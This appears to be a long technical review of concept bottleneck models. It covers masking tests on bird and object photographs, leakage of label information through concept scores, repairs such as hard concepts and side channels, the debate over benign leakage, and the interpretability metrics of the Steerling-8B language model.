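Masking can also rank models differently from worst-case leakage. One seven-layer network had the maximum leakage of 1.000, but its predictions changed by 0.500 when a mask hid the right shape and by only 0.052 when it hid another, so it evidently relied on the right shape in ordinary images. A concept embedding model had a lower leakage of 0.724, yet its predictions changed almost as much under an irrelevant mask (0.355) as under the relevant one (0.380). Raman and colleagues recommend such models partly because of their lower leakage, but the ordinary network did better under masking.

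The test with natural changes also has a weakness, because both images have the same value for the concept, and a predictor that is confident and right about both will pass wherever it looks. With independent shapes, a predictor can be right about new combinations only by looking in the right place, so the score of 0.06 is good evidence that it does. With birds, it could identify the species and infer the tail color from that. Training on half of the combinations lowered the score to 0.14 on photographs of birds and everyday objects, but this is weaker evidence about which pixels the predictors used.

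### Hiding the tail

Raman and colleagues ran the masking test on real images from the CUB bird photographs and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The COCO concepts were the presence of ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons. On CUB, they blacked out the area around a body part, except for pixels closer to another part. The table shows the average change in the predictions. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a random vector to express uncertainty, and the label-free model gets its concepts from other AI models instead of human annotators.

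| Model | Birds, relevant mask | Birds, irrelevant mask | Objects, relevant mask | Objects, irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

On birds, masking the part a concept describes had almost the same effect as masking another part. The models still predicted the color of a hidden tail, and Raman and colleagues conclude that the models inferred it from the body or head. Filling the mask with average colors instead of black gave similar results. Hiding the object's own region had a larger effect in the everyday scenes, but still a modest one.

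The small changes also mean that no other single region was essential. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) interprets such results as insensitivity to the concept's region. If the head, breast and wings each identify the species, a model can still infer the tail's color when any one of them is missing.

Other tests on the same birds gave similar results. In one example in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) removed the bird's entire head, and the predicted probability of a gray forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. They also drew a 90-pixel-wide box around the point that mattered most for each concept. With ordinary concept bottlenecks on eight networks, the box contained the right body part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. In an image of the usual 224 × 224 pixels,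 such a box covers 16% of the area, so the worst of these models did no better than a randomly placed box.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested two label-free models by blanking out the relevant parts of each image. Their concept scores kept 87% and 90% of their value. The paper's own model, trained with an extra loss that rewards using the right part of the image, still kept 79%.

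### Correlated concepts and species labels

Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about how well a predictor can do without looking at a concept's region. Suppose it knows some other concepts perfectly. Call a value of one of them a clue if it occurs in at least a share β of images and, when it occurs, indicates the missing concept correctly with a probability of at least 1 − α. With s such clues, the predictor can achieve an error of at most

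α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The predictor goes through the clues in order, follows the first that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. The α term accounts for misleading clues, and the other term accounts for images without any clue. With three clues that each occur in half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.125, or 17.5%.

The proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue is missing, which is valid only if the clues occur independently. If three clues always appear together, in the same half of the images, they help no more than one clue would, and the other half of the images have none. Even without independence, a predictor can be accurate while reading the wrong part of the image. If tail color matches back color in 95% of images, a predictor that reads only the back is right about the tail 95% of the time. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but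 not that training will find them.

Training on CUB strongly rewards predictors for inferring concepts from other parts of the image, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with the original annotations of individual photographs and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. A predictor that reported just what the annotators saw would therefore be about 82% accurate by the species labels, yet standard models reached about 95%. To score that high, a model has to report typical features of the species that the photograph may not show. Some of the disagreement comes from annotation errors, since only one person labelled each photograph, so 82% is not an exact limit. Still, the masking results on birds are partly a consequence of training on species labels.

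### What varied data can repair

A predictor that relies on the wrong concept makes more errors when concepts appear in more varied combinations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with images of three playing cards, where each concept was the presence of a particular card. When the hands were random, a saliency method attributed 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts to the right card. A network trained without concept labels scored 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give.

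They also trained models on only six fixed hands. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so a model could not learn from the labels which card was which. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the models learned to find it. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% with both the random and the fixed hands, even though models trained on the fixed hands predicted most concepts from the wrong cards.

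On chest X-rays, at most about 40% of the positive evidence for a concept fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Models trained with varied combinations did better on some signs of disease, such as consolidation, and worse on others, such as lung opacity. Many of the training labels were uncertain or missing, which may have contributed to these results.

Concept predictors trained on too few combinations of concepts tend to repeat those combinations. In the earlier version of their study, Raman and colleagues trained models on 20 of 288 combinations of shape, size, color and position. For new combinations, the models' predictions shifted towards those in the training data.

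Varied data can't guarantee isolation, though. The triangles and squares were already independent, but worst-case changes could still reverse the predictions. More photographs would not help either if their labels still described the species instead of the visible bird.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

A designer can also enforce isolation through the architecture. Saralajew and colleagues built a concept predictor on BagNet-33 that scores each concept using only the 33-pixel patch that best matches it. Its concept accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 95.8% for a standard ResNet-50. They also checked how often the chosen patch lay near the right body part, counting only visible parts and correct predictions.

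| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on species labels, the model often used a patch of the head to predict the color of the wing or tail. Each score depended on one small patch, as designed, but the architecture did not determine which patch the model would learn to use. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135. Training on labels for individual photographs made the model rely less on the head, but it still rarely found tails and legs.

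Huang and colleagues had more success by comparing regions of the image with learned prototypes and adding losses that keep the network's features aligned with positions in the image. Their models placed the box over the right part in 42% to 71% of cases, with no drop in accuracy. These figures come from the models' own maps, while those for ordinary concept bottlenecks come from a saliency method, so part of the gain may be due to the difference in measurement.

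A stricter approach cuts out the relevant region before predicting anything. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation network to extract parts of an image and mask everything else. The concept predictor then can't use the masked pixels, but the segmentation network processes the whole image, so the outline of a cut-out could still carry information about the rest of it. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the model used no segmentation on CUB and treated the whole photograph as one part, so it could still predict a tail concept from the bird's head.

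## Whether leakage should be removed or tolerated

Cropping an image to the right part controls which pixels a concept score can draw on, but the score's decimals can still pass extra information to the label stage. Most researchers treat this leakage as a fault. Their repairs all have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy, longer computing time or poorer readability. A position paper from 2026 argues that models with incomplete lists of concepts should be allowed to leak, as long as people can still correct them.

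### Rounding the scores

The simplest repair combines hard concepts with independent training. The label stage learns from the true concepts, and at test time it receives each predicted concept only as a yes or no. Rounding removes the difference between a prediction of 0.91 and one of 0.97, and independent training does not reward the concept stage for producing that difference.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared hard and soft models on the CUB bird photographs. Its hard models sample many sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities, then average the resulting predictions.

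| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model usually identified the species but almost never got every concept right. It probably got a few wrong in nearly every photograph, since Koh and colleagues had found only about 3.5 wrong concepts per photograph in their joint model.

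The comparison favors the hard models in two ways. The concept networks in the first and third rows have the same training objective, so the gap between 48.1% and 68.0% presumably comes from other settings, such as 150 passes through the data instead of 60. The hard models also used a small neural network as their label stage, while the soft ones used a linear layer, so the hard models' logits are no longer sums over concepts.

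The autoregressive version fixes a weakness of hard concepts. Suppose a blurred animal is equally likely to have fur or scales. If the model draws the two concepts independently, a quarter of the draws have both and another quarter have neither. An autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order and uses each answer in the next prediction, so once it has drawn "fur" it can rule out "scales". This raised species accuracy by 2.2 points, but total training time on the bird dataset more than doubled.

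Rounding also discards real uncertainty. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built an artificial dataset in which a concept's ambiguity is evidence for one of the labels. A model with rounded concepts reached 51.9% accuracy. Running the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging them raised accuracy to 95.2%. On a dataset whose concept carries no information about the label, soft scores reached 85.6% through leakage, while the averaged rounded scores stayed at chance.

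Lockhart and colleagues regard the 95.2% as free of leakage. Makonnen and colleagues' definition counts it as leakage, because the scores contain information about the label that the true yes-or-no concept values do not. They disagree about whether a concept score should reflect only whether the concept is present or also how clearly it shows.

### Locating leakage and penalizing it

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow leakage but mark where it enters. They first train a decision tree on the true concepts, which sorts the images into groups with yes-or-no questions. For each final group, they train a second tree that can also use the soft scores of the concepts on that group's path. The minimum group size stays the same, so any further split must come from the extra information in the scores.

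Suppose 100 images reach the same group, half with each label, and splitting them by whether the score for "long" exceeds 0.93 gives two groups of 50, in each of which 90% of the images share a label. The uncertainty about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the tree has gained 0.53 bits from leakage, and the user can see which images the leakage affects. However, a path through a tree has no separate contributions to add up. The method also finds only leakage that a tree can exploit by splitting on one score at a time.

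Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, put leakage into the training loss. Their model, f-CBM, pays a penalty for each concept of

[(I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]²,

a squared version of the concepts-task leakage score. They estimate the information with smooth curves, so that gradient descent can reduce it. They also replace the linear label stage with one learned curve per concept and class. The logit is still a sum, now of the same form as in a neural additive model, and the concept stage has less need to compensate for a label stage that is too simple.

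In a test on news articles with pictures, the penalty cut task leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. f-CBM was also the only one of four models whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. The loss of accuracy was larger on 15 species of birds, where f-CBM reached 79.3%, compared with 91.3% for an unrestricted network and 66.2% for an independently trained model.

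Moreau and colleagues say that f-CBM leaks far less than its rivals on every dataset, but in their own results with the larger of two pretrained networks, the independent model leaked less on birds, at 0.025 against 0.045 for f-CBM. Low scores may also understate leakage. The "true" concepts are similarity scores from other AI models, which may already contain information about the category, and the penalty does not count any of that information as leakage. Small leaks across many concepts can also add up. The news model had a leakage score of 0.005 and 195 concepts. If every concept leaked that much and each leaked something different, together they could in principle reveal almost the whole label.

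Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" for decisions that rest on irrelevant information. Their metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, would presumably penalize a model in which "feathers" raises the score for a bicycle. They report that models can match the best accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively. However, the exact score for a relevant concept such as "wheels" could still encode the label.

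Two other repairs from 2026 limit what the concept layer can hold. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the information that concepts retain about the input while preserving their information about the label. This should remove irrelevant detail, but it also preserves leaked information about the label. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* uses static concept vectors instead of ones that vary with each image, which leaves less room for details of the individual image.

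### A side channel in the open

A side channel gives the missing information a place of its own. Havasi and colleagues add up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables z, which the model learns from the image and passes to the label stage next to the named concepts. With a linear label stage, the logit would be

w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + v₁z₁ + … + vₘzₘ + b.

This moves the hidden information without removing it. If the named concepts contribute 2 points to a logit and the unnamed variables contribute 5, a reader still doesn't know what most of the score is based on, but can see that 5 points are unexplained. If the same information had leaked into the concept scores, all 7 points would have been attributed to named concepts.

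Corrections also become safer. In the earlier cancer treatment example, correcting the tumor grade erased hidden information about the spread of the disease. Putting that information in a side channel lets the clinician correct the grade without erasing anything else.

A side channel can also be switched off. Havasi and colleagues train a small network to guess z from the named concepts, and the model can average over those guesses instead of reading z from the image. Its predictions then depend on the image only through the named concepts, and its accuracy matches that of a model built without a side channel. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of completeness,

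C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. If the concepts provide 2 bits and the concepts and image together provide 2.5, C is 0.8.

The architecture allows the side channel to duplicate the named concepts. If z also encodes wing color, correcting the wing-color concept changes only part of the evidence. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their model without any loss for predictions made from corrected concepts. With 20 unnamed variables it responded to corrections, but with 500 its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. The full model, whose training also penalizes wrong predictions made from the true concepts, responded at both sizes. Havasi and colleagues' side channel did not have this problem, probably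 because their label stage always receives the true concepts during training and so learns to rely on them.

Marcou and colleagues' model also updates the side channel when a user corrects a concept, using what it has learned about how concepts and the channel's unnamed variables vary together. If a concept's logit has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with an unnamed variable, raising the logit from −1 to 2 raises the variable by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A fixed side channel would have left the variable unchanged, but the user still can't tell what the variable represents.

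### The case for benign leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote several studies of what goes wrong in concept models, presented *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* at ICML in July 2026. The argument starts from the fact that concept lists are incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. A model confined to the listed concepts can't use anything else in the image that would help predict the image's label. Users generally put accuracy first, so they probably won't use a strict model that is much less accurate.

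Marcou and colleagues reduced a dataset of 50 animal classes from 85 concepts to 9. A linear classifier given the true values of those 9 concepts reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a hard concept model and 91.8% for their model with a side channel. Even with perfect concept predictions, a linear label stage would have scored about 16 points below the side-channel model.

The bird data support the argument less well than they seem to. With 22 concepts, the hard model reached 47.9% accuracy and the side-channel model reached 68.2%. But a linear classifier given the true concept values reached 84.9%, well above the 64.8% of an unrestricted network. The 22 concepts contain enough information for much higher accuracy, so most of the hard model's shortfall comes from errors in predicting them. Leakage helps here mainly by making up for those errors.

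Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction replaces and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and let R stand for all the residuals. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so the residuals contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts. The second, localization, is

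I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. It requires that the replaceable part add as much information about the label as the true concept does. If a residual duplicated the concept, the replaceable part would add nothing, and correcting it would have little effect.

### Training for correction

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual loss,

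λ_int × (task loss after setting every concept to its true value).

In the earlier example of a hidden code, the scores were 0.91 and 0.97 for the two labels. Setting the score to its true value of 1 gives a logit of 6 on every image. The average loss is then about 3.0, far worse than the 0.69 from giving each label a probability of 0.5, so the new term heavily penalizes this code. If the model has a side channel, the objective therefore encourages it to avoid the penalty by moving the leakage there, where a correction does not overwrite it.

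The proof that this works for sufficiency is short. If corrections are localized and the label stage is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of the new loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change the first term on the right, so minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing the information in the residuals.

The proof assumes localization, but the loss doesn't directly enforce it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a concept's value where the correction supplies it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, an ordinary network trained with the new loss, but with no loss for predicting concepts, became correctable through 22 chosen neurons. These neurons came to track their concepts with an AUC of 80.8% (chance is 50%).

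The main experiment used the 22-concept version of the bird data to compare a model with 500 unnamed units to a strict, independently trained model.

| Measure | 500 unnamed units, new loss | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top-5 weights shared with a strict model | 4.31 of 5 | 4.45 of 5 |

The leaky model was also more accurate than the strict one over the whole course of corrections. The last row of the table measures whether the same concepts are important in both models. For each species, it counts how many of the five concepts with the largest weights in the label stage are the same as in a strict model. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45 on average, while the leaky model trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with a strict model.

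The experiments disprove the general claim that leakage makes a model impossible to correct. They also show that leakage is benign only if the model keeps the leaked information somewhere that corrections don't overwrite. On the animal data, a joint model with one number per concept and no side channel started out more accurate than the strict model, then lost accuracy as the first corrections overwrote its leaked information.

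Comparing weights gives weaker evidence, because an unnamed unit with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its value is large. Many small contributions can also add up to more than a few big ones. Five concepts that contribute 2 points each add 10 to a logit, while 500 unnamed units that contribute 0.1 each add 50, and none of those units would appear among the top five. Adding up the contributions of the named and unnamed parts would have answered the question more directly.

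### Correcting a few concepts at a time

A doctor who uses a model with 50 concepts will check only a few of them. The new loss covers only the case in which every concept is correct, and correcting just some of them can do harm.

Suppose the label is yes when at least one of two concepts is present. Only the second is present, but the model predicts only the first, so it answers yes and is right by luck. If a user corrects only the first concept, both concepts are marked absent and the model answers no. Correcting the second as well restores the right answer. This example involves no leakage, so partial corrections can hurt a strict model too.

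In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, study models with side channels. They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Neither condition restricts how the label stage reacts to a corrected concept next to an unchanged residual, and the proof relies on this. The position paper had already acknowledged that its conditions can't guarantee useful corrections without a suitable label stage.

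They then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the loss from the position paper, correcting all the concepts slightly reduced the average task loss, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state worse than no correction. A further loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse, lowered this to 51.4%.

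The harm behind those percentages was small on average. The worst point along an order raised the average task loss by 0.0054, or by 0.0004 with the further loss, and species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. These are averages over many birds, so a user correcting one case could see a much larger effect. The harm also grew as the concept lists became less complete, and incomplete lists are the situation benign leakage is meant for.

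### What a reader can reconstruct

Critics also object that leakage keeps users from telling how the model decided by reading its concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate this with a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to predict that a person is male. The explanation cites youth, which played no part in the prediction. They add in a footnote, though, that it isn't clear whether leakage should be avoided at all costs.

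Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts can't fully explain a strict model's predictions either. This conflates two kinds of explanation. A strict model's concepts may not explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they fully determine the model's answer. Anyone with the concept values and the weights can compute that answer by hand, even when it is wrong. With 500 unnamed units in the sum, nobody can compute it from the concepts alone.

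Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that many claims about leakage harming interpretability are unfalsifiable because their proponents never define interpretability. That is a fair complaint about much of the literature, but reconstruction is easy to test. A researcher can give people or a program only the named concepts and count how often they correctly predict the model's output. A strict model with hard concepts would score 100%. Havasi and colleagues' switch provides a similar test for side channels, but the position paper reports no comparable test.

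Part of the dispute is factual. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes both the leakage and the correctability of concept embedding models to random corrections during training. The same training can also produce the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues found, which makes corrections look more effective than they are. Both findings can be true. If they are, an increase in accuracy as concepts are corrected is weak evidence that the model uses its concepts as a person would.

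The rest of the dispute is about what interpretability is for. A model with a side channel can serve a radiologist who wants an accurate second opinion and a way to add information, and a strict model that is wrong more often would offer little benefit. An auditor who has to establish that a loan decision did not depend on ethnicity needs to know everything that entered the score, so a large unnamed contribution is a reason to reject the model, even if it responds well to corrections. Leakage inside the concept scores serves neither well, because it mislabels a contribution, and the leaked information disappears when someone corrects the concept.

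Corrections may also fail when the data change, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites an earlier study of that effect with the same lead author. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. In a strict model, a doctor who enters every concept by hand removes the image from the decision, so the new machine has no effect on it. With a side channel, information from the unfamiliar image still reaches the decision, and correcting the named concepts cannot repair that information.

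In the position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry about shortcuts legitimate but sets it aside as a general weakness of neural networks. Shortcuts are patterns that predict the label in the training data for the wrong reasons. They are hard to separate from leakage, though, because sufficiency requires the residuals to keep everything in the image that helps predict the label. If X-rays from the ward for severe cases carry a printed marker, the marker helps predict the label, and a model that ignored it would not meet the condition. A strict model's concept stage might pick up the marker too, but a doctor who corrected the concepts would remove its influence, whereas the influence of a marker in a side channel would remain after every correction.

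## Steerling-8B, a language model with a sum over concepts

Steerling-8B generates text and has 33,732 named concepts, whereas the concept models described so far classify birds, X-rays or news articles with a few hundred at most. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the company's technical report in June. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) still called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The model combines named concepts with a large side channel. Its designers report that such models become easier to interpret as they grow, which is the main evidence against the view that harder training must erode a model's parts.

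### How a word gets its score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling is a diffusion model, which starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one by one, beginning with whichever it is most confident about. For each masked position, a transformer turns the text into a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would multiply h by a vector W_y for each possible word y to get that word's logit. Steerling first writes h as

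h = k̂ + û + ε.

The term k̂ comes from the known concepts, which have names. The model gives each one an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a vector that it has learned for that concept. The term û is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because multiplying by W_y is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

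ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

In the released model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones enter the sum. Suppose the text reads "The striker scored a late" and the model is scoring the word "goal".

| Part | Activation | Concept vector times word vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Known concept "finance" | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
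| An unknown concept | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Residual | – | – | 0.5 |
| Logit of "goal" | | | 5.0 |

The sum is exact, but so is any split with a leftover term. If the model wrongly gave "football" an activation of 0.1, the concept's contribution would fall to 0.3, the residual would rise to 2.9, and the logit would still be 5.0. Madsen and colleagues note that with the residual included, the three terms always add up to the original h. So when the model runs normally, the concept layer has no effect on the output, and even random concepts would give an exact decomposition.

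Training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later, so that predictions get worse unless the concepts carry the information. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual altogether in a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual, so they kept the residual.

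### Where the activations come from

The model splits its score into separate concept contributions, but each contribution can depend on the whole context. The activation of "football" is computed from h, which can draw on all the preceding text and the rest of the current block. Changing one word early in an article can therefore change every concept's contribution to the score of a word at the end. In a BagNet, by contrast, each contribution depends on only one small patch of the image.

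Steerling uses a separate method, integrated gradients, to show which input words mattered. The method moves each word's vector in small steps from the vector for a masked token to the real one and adds up how sensitive the logit is along the way. Madsen and colleagues argue that this works better in Steerling than in other language models because Steerling has learned from masked text how to represent a missing word. But training covers only the two ends of the path, never a vector that is half mask and half "striker", so the scores are still estimates made after the fact.

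Backpack language models, from 2023, are an earlier design that sums vectors. Madsen and colleagues describe them as much smaller than Steerling, with interpretable sense vectors attached to each token instead of named concepts. A word's sense vectors stay the same in every text, while their weights depend on the full context, like the input-dependent weights in some of the image models. Steerling similarly combines fixed concept vectors with activations that depend on the context. But a Backpack's vectors belong to words in the text, so a reader can at least see which word each term came from.

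### The concept library and its labels

No existing library of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs built one called Atlas. An AI model tagged 44 million passages with about 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs then clustered the tags, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, from broad themes to details such as a particular machine learning technique. A second model then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Steerling trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters.

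Atlas names concepts well. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most typical of each concept and rated how well different names fitted them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages are less accurate. An AI judge gave them an average relevance score of 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The model can therefore learn a well-named concept from many passages that are only loosely about it.

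The labels also cover whole passages, usually of 150 tokens or more, without specifying which words express the concept. The training loss combines the activations of the masked tokens in a passage into

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

For instance, two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75. If a passage is about sports and one token has an activation of 0.99, the loss is near its minimum whatever the other tokens' activations are. The model can therefore learn for itself which words are about sports. It can also use the pattern of activations for something else, much as a selector can encode a digit in the position of a black pixel.

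Steerling averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computation in training, average 57.8%. Steerling beats LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and trails OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Its gap with comparable models widened when Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions. That version averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, while the five comparable models average 45.4%.

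These models differ in their training data as well as their design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the layer on the same data. As computation increased, loss fell somewhat faster in the models with the layer. They attribute this to the smallest models, in which a fixed library of 33,732 concepts takes up most of the parameters. At least in this range, the extra loss from the layer did not grow with scale.

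### Sports with gender inside

Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires that the variables take part in computing the output and that the explanation meet both conditions of their removal test, which are accurate predictions and changes familiar from training. An explanation is semantically faithful if the names accurately describe what the variables encode and the explained parts account for a stated share of the prediction, with the rest reported.

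They count leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness, as in the earlier example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose the concept's activation is 0.95 when the text is about a woman and 0.85 when it is about a man. If the dot product of its vector and the vector for the word "she" is 20, "sports" adds 19 to the logit of "she" in the first case and 17 in the second. If an unknown concept adds −18 and the residual adds 0.5 in both cases, the logit is 1.5 when the text is about a woman and −0.5 when it is about a man.

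Causal faithfulness is perfect here. Lowering the activation by 0.1 while holding the other terms fixed lowers the logit by exactly 2, the amount calculated from the contributions. But a reader would conclude that the model wrote "she" because the text was about sports.

The technical report calls leakage a risk and describes steps against it, but it doesn't measure leakage inside the known concepts. Guide Labs has the labels needed to do so. Atlas includes 38 labels for references to demographic groups, so a researcher could take passages labelled "sports", split them by the gender they refer to, and check whether the activation of "sports" predicts that gender.

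### What the four metrics can detect

Madsen and colleagues track interpretability with four metrics. The table shows their values after the main training run, after a shorter second stage with more mathematics and code, and after training on instructions.

| Metric | Main run | Second stage | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
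| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept loss measures how well the activations match the labels on new text. A value of 0.002 is weak evidence of a good match because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. Atlas assigns about eight concepts to a passage, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This shows that Steerling recognizes its concepts, but it doesn't rule out leakage.

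The independence loss measures whether the known and unknown terms, k̂ and û, vary together. It detects only linear relationships, and its value depends on the size of the terms. If every known contribution shrank by half, the loss would fall to a quarter, even though the two terms would overlap just as much. It also can't detect gender information in the "sports" concept unless the unknown concepts contain gender information too. In the main run, this loss adjusts only the unknown concepts, so it pushes them to drop whatever the known concepts already contain, including any leaked information.

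Concept contribution is the metric that bears on how much of a prediction the concepts explain. For the word that the model predicts, it is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The value of 0.876 means that the residual accounts for about 12% of the total, rather more than the "small correction term" in Guide Labs' software documentation. But the formula adds known and unknown concepts together, so contributions of 0 from known concepts, 9 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual would give 0.9. The technical report does not give a separate figure for known concepts, so readers cannot tell from it how much of a typical prediction has a named explanation.

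There is indirect evidence that the unknown concepts matter a great deal. They are trained to reproduce everything in h that the known concepts leave out. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues compressed the unknown concepts' vectors, which lowered concept contribution in a small model from about 0.90 to 0.80. The known concepts kept their full vectors and their alignment stayed the same, so the metric evidently depends on how well the unknown concepts reproduce that remainder.

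Contributions that cancel also raise the metric. In the example with "she", the known term of 19 and the unknown term of −18 sum to only 1, but the concept contribution is 37/37.5, which gives the hidden code a score of 99%.

Some unknown concepts have a recognizable meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. People identified these meanings after training, as they do with the learned concepts of self-explaining networks. But the model has about three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, plus a residual, so Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* goes too far in claiming that the concept layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

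For the last metric, alignment, an AI judge reads the words that a concept's vector promotes most and rates how well they match the concept's name. No loss in the main run directly rewards this match, so a score near 4 is impressive. But the metric covers only the concept's vector, and leakage can occur in the activation that multiplies it. A "sports" vector that mainly promotes words such as "match" and "league" can score a 5 even if its activation encodes gender.

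### Larger models and longer training

Madsen and colleagues trained a series of small models with concept layers to study the effect of scale. All four metrics improved with more computation, in both diffusion models and ordinary next-word models. In the diffusion models, a tenfold increase in computation raised concept contribution by about 0.07 and alignment by about 0.45 points. They then used the small models to predict the metrics for Steerling, which took about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in the series. They made one set of predictions from computation alone and another from the number of parameters and the amount of text separately.

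| Metric | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and text | Steerling after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
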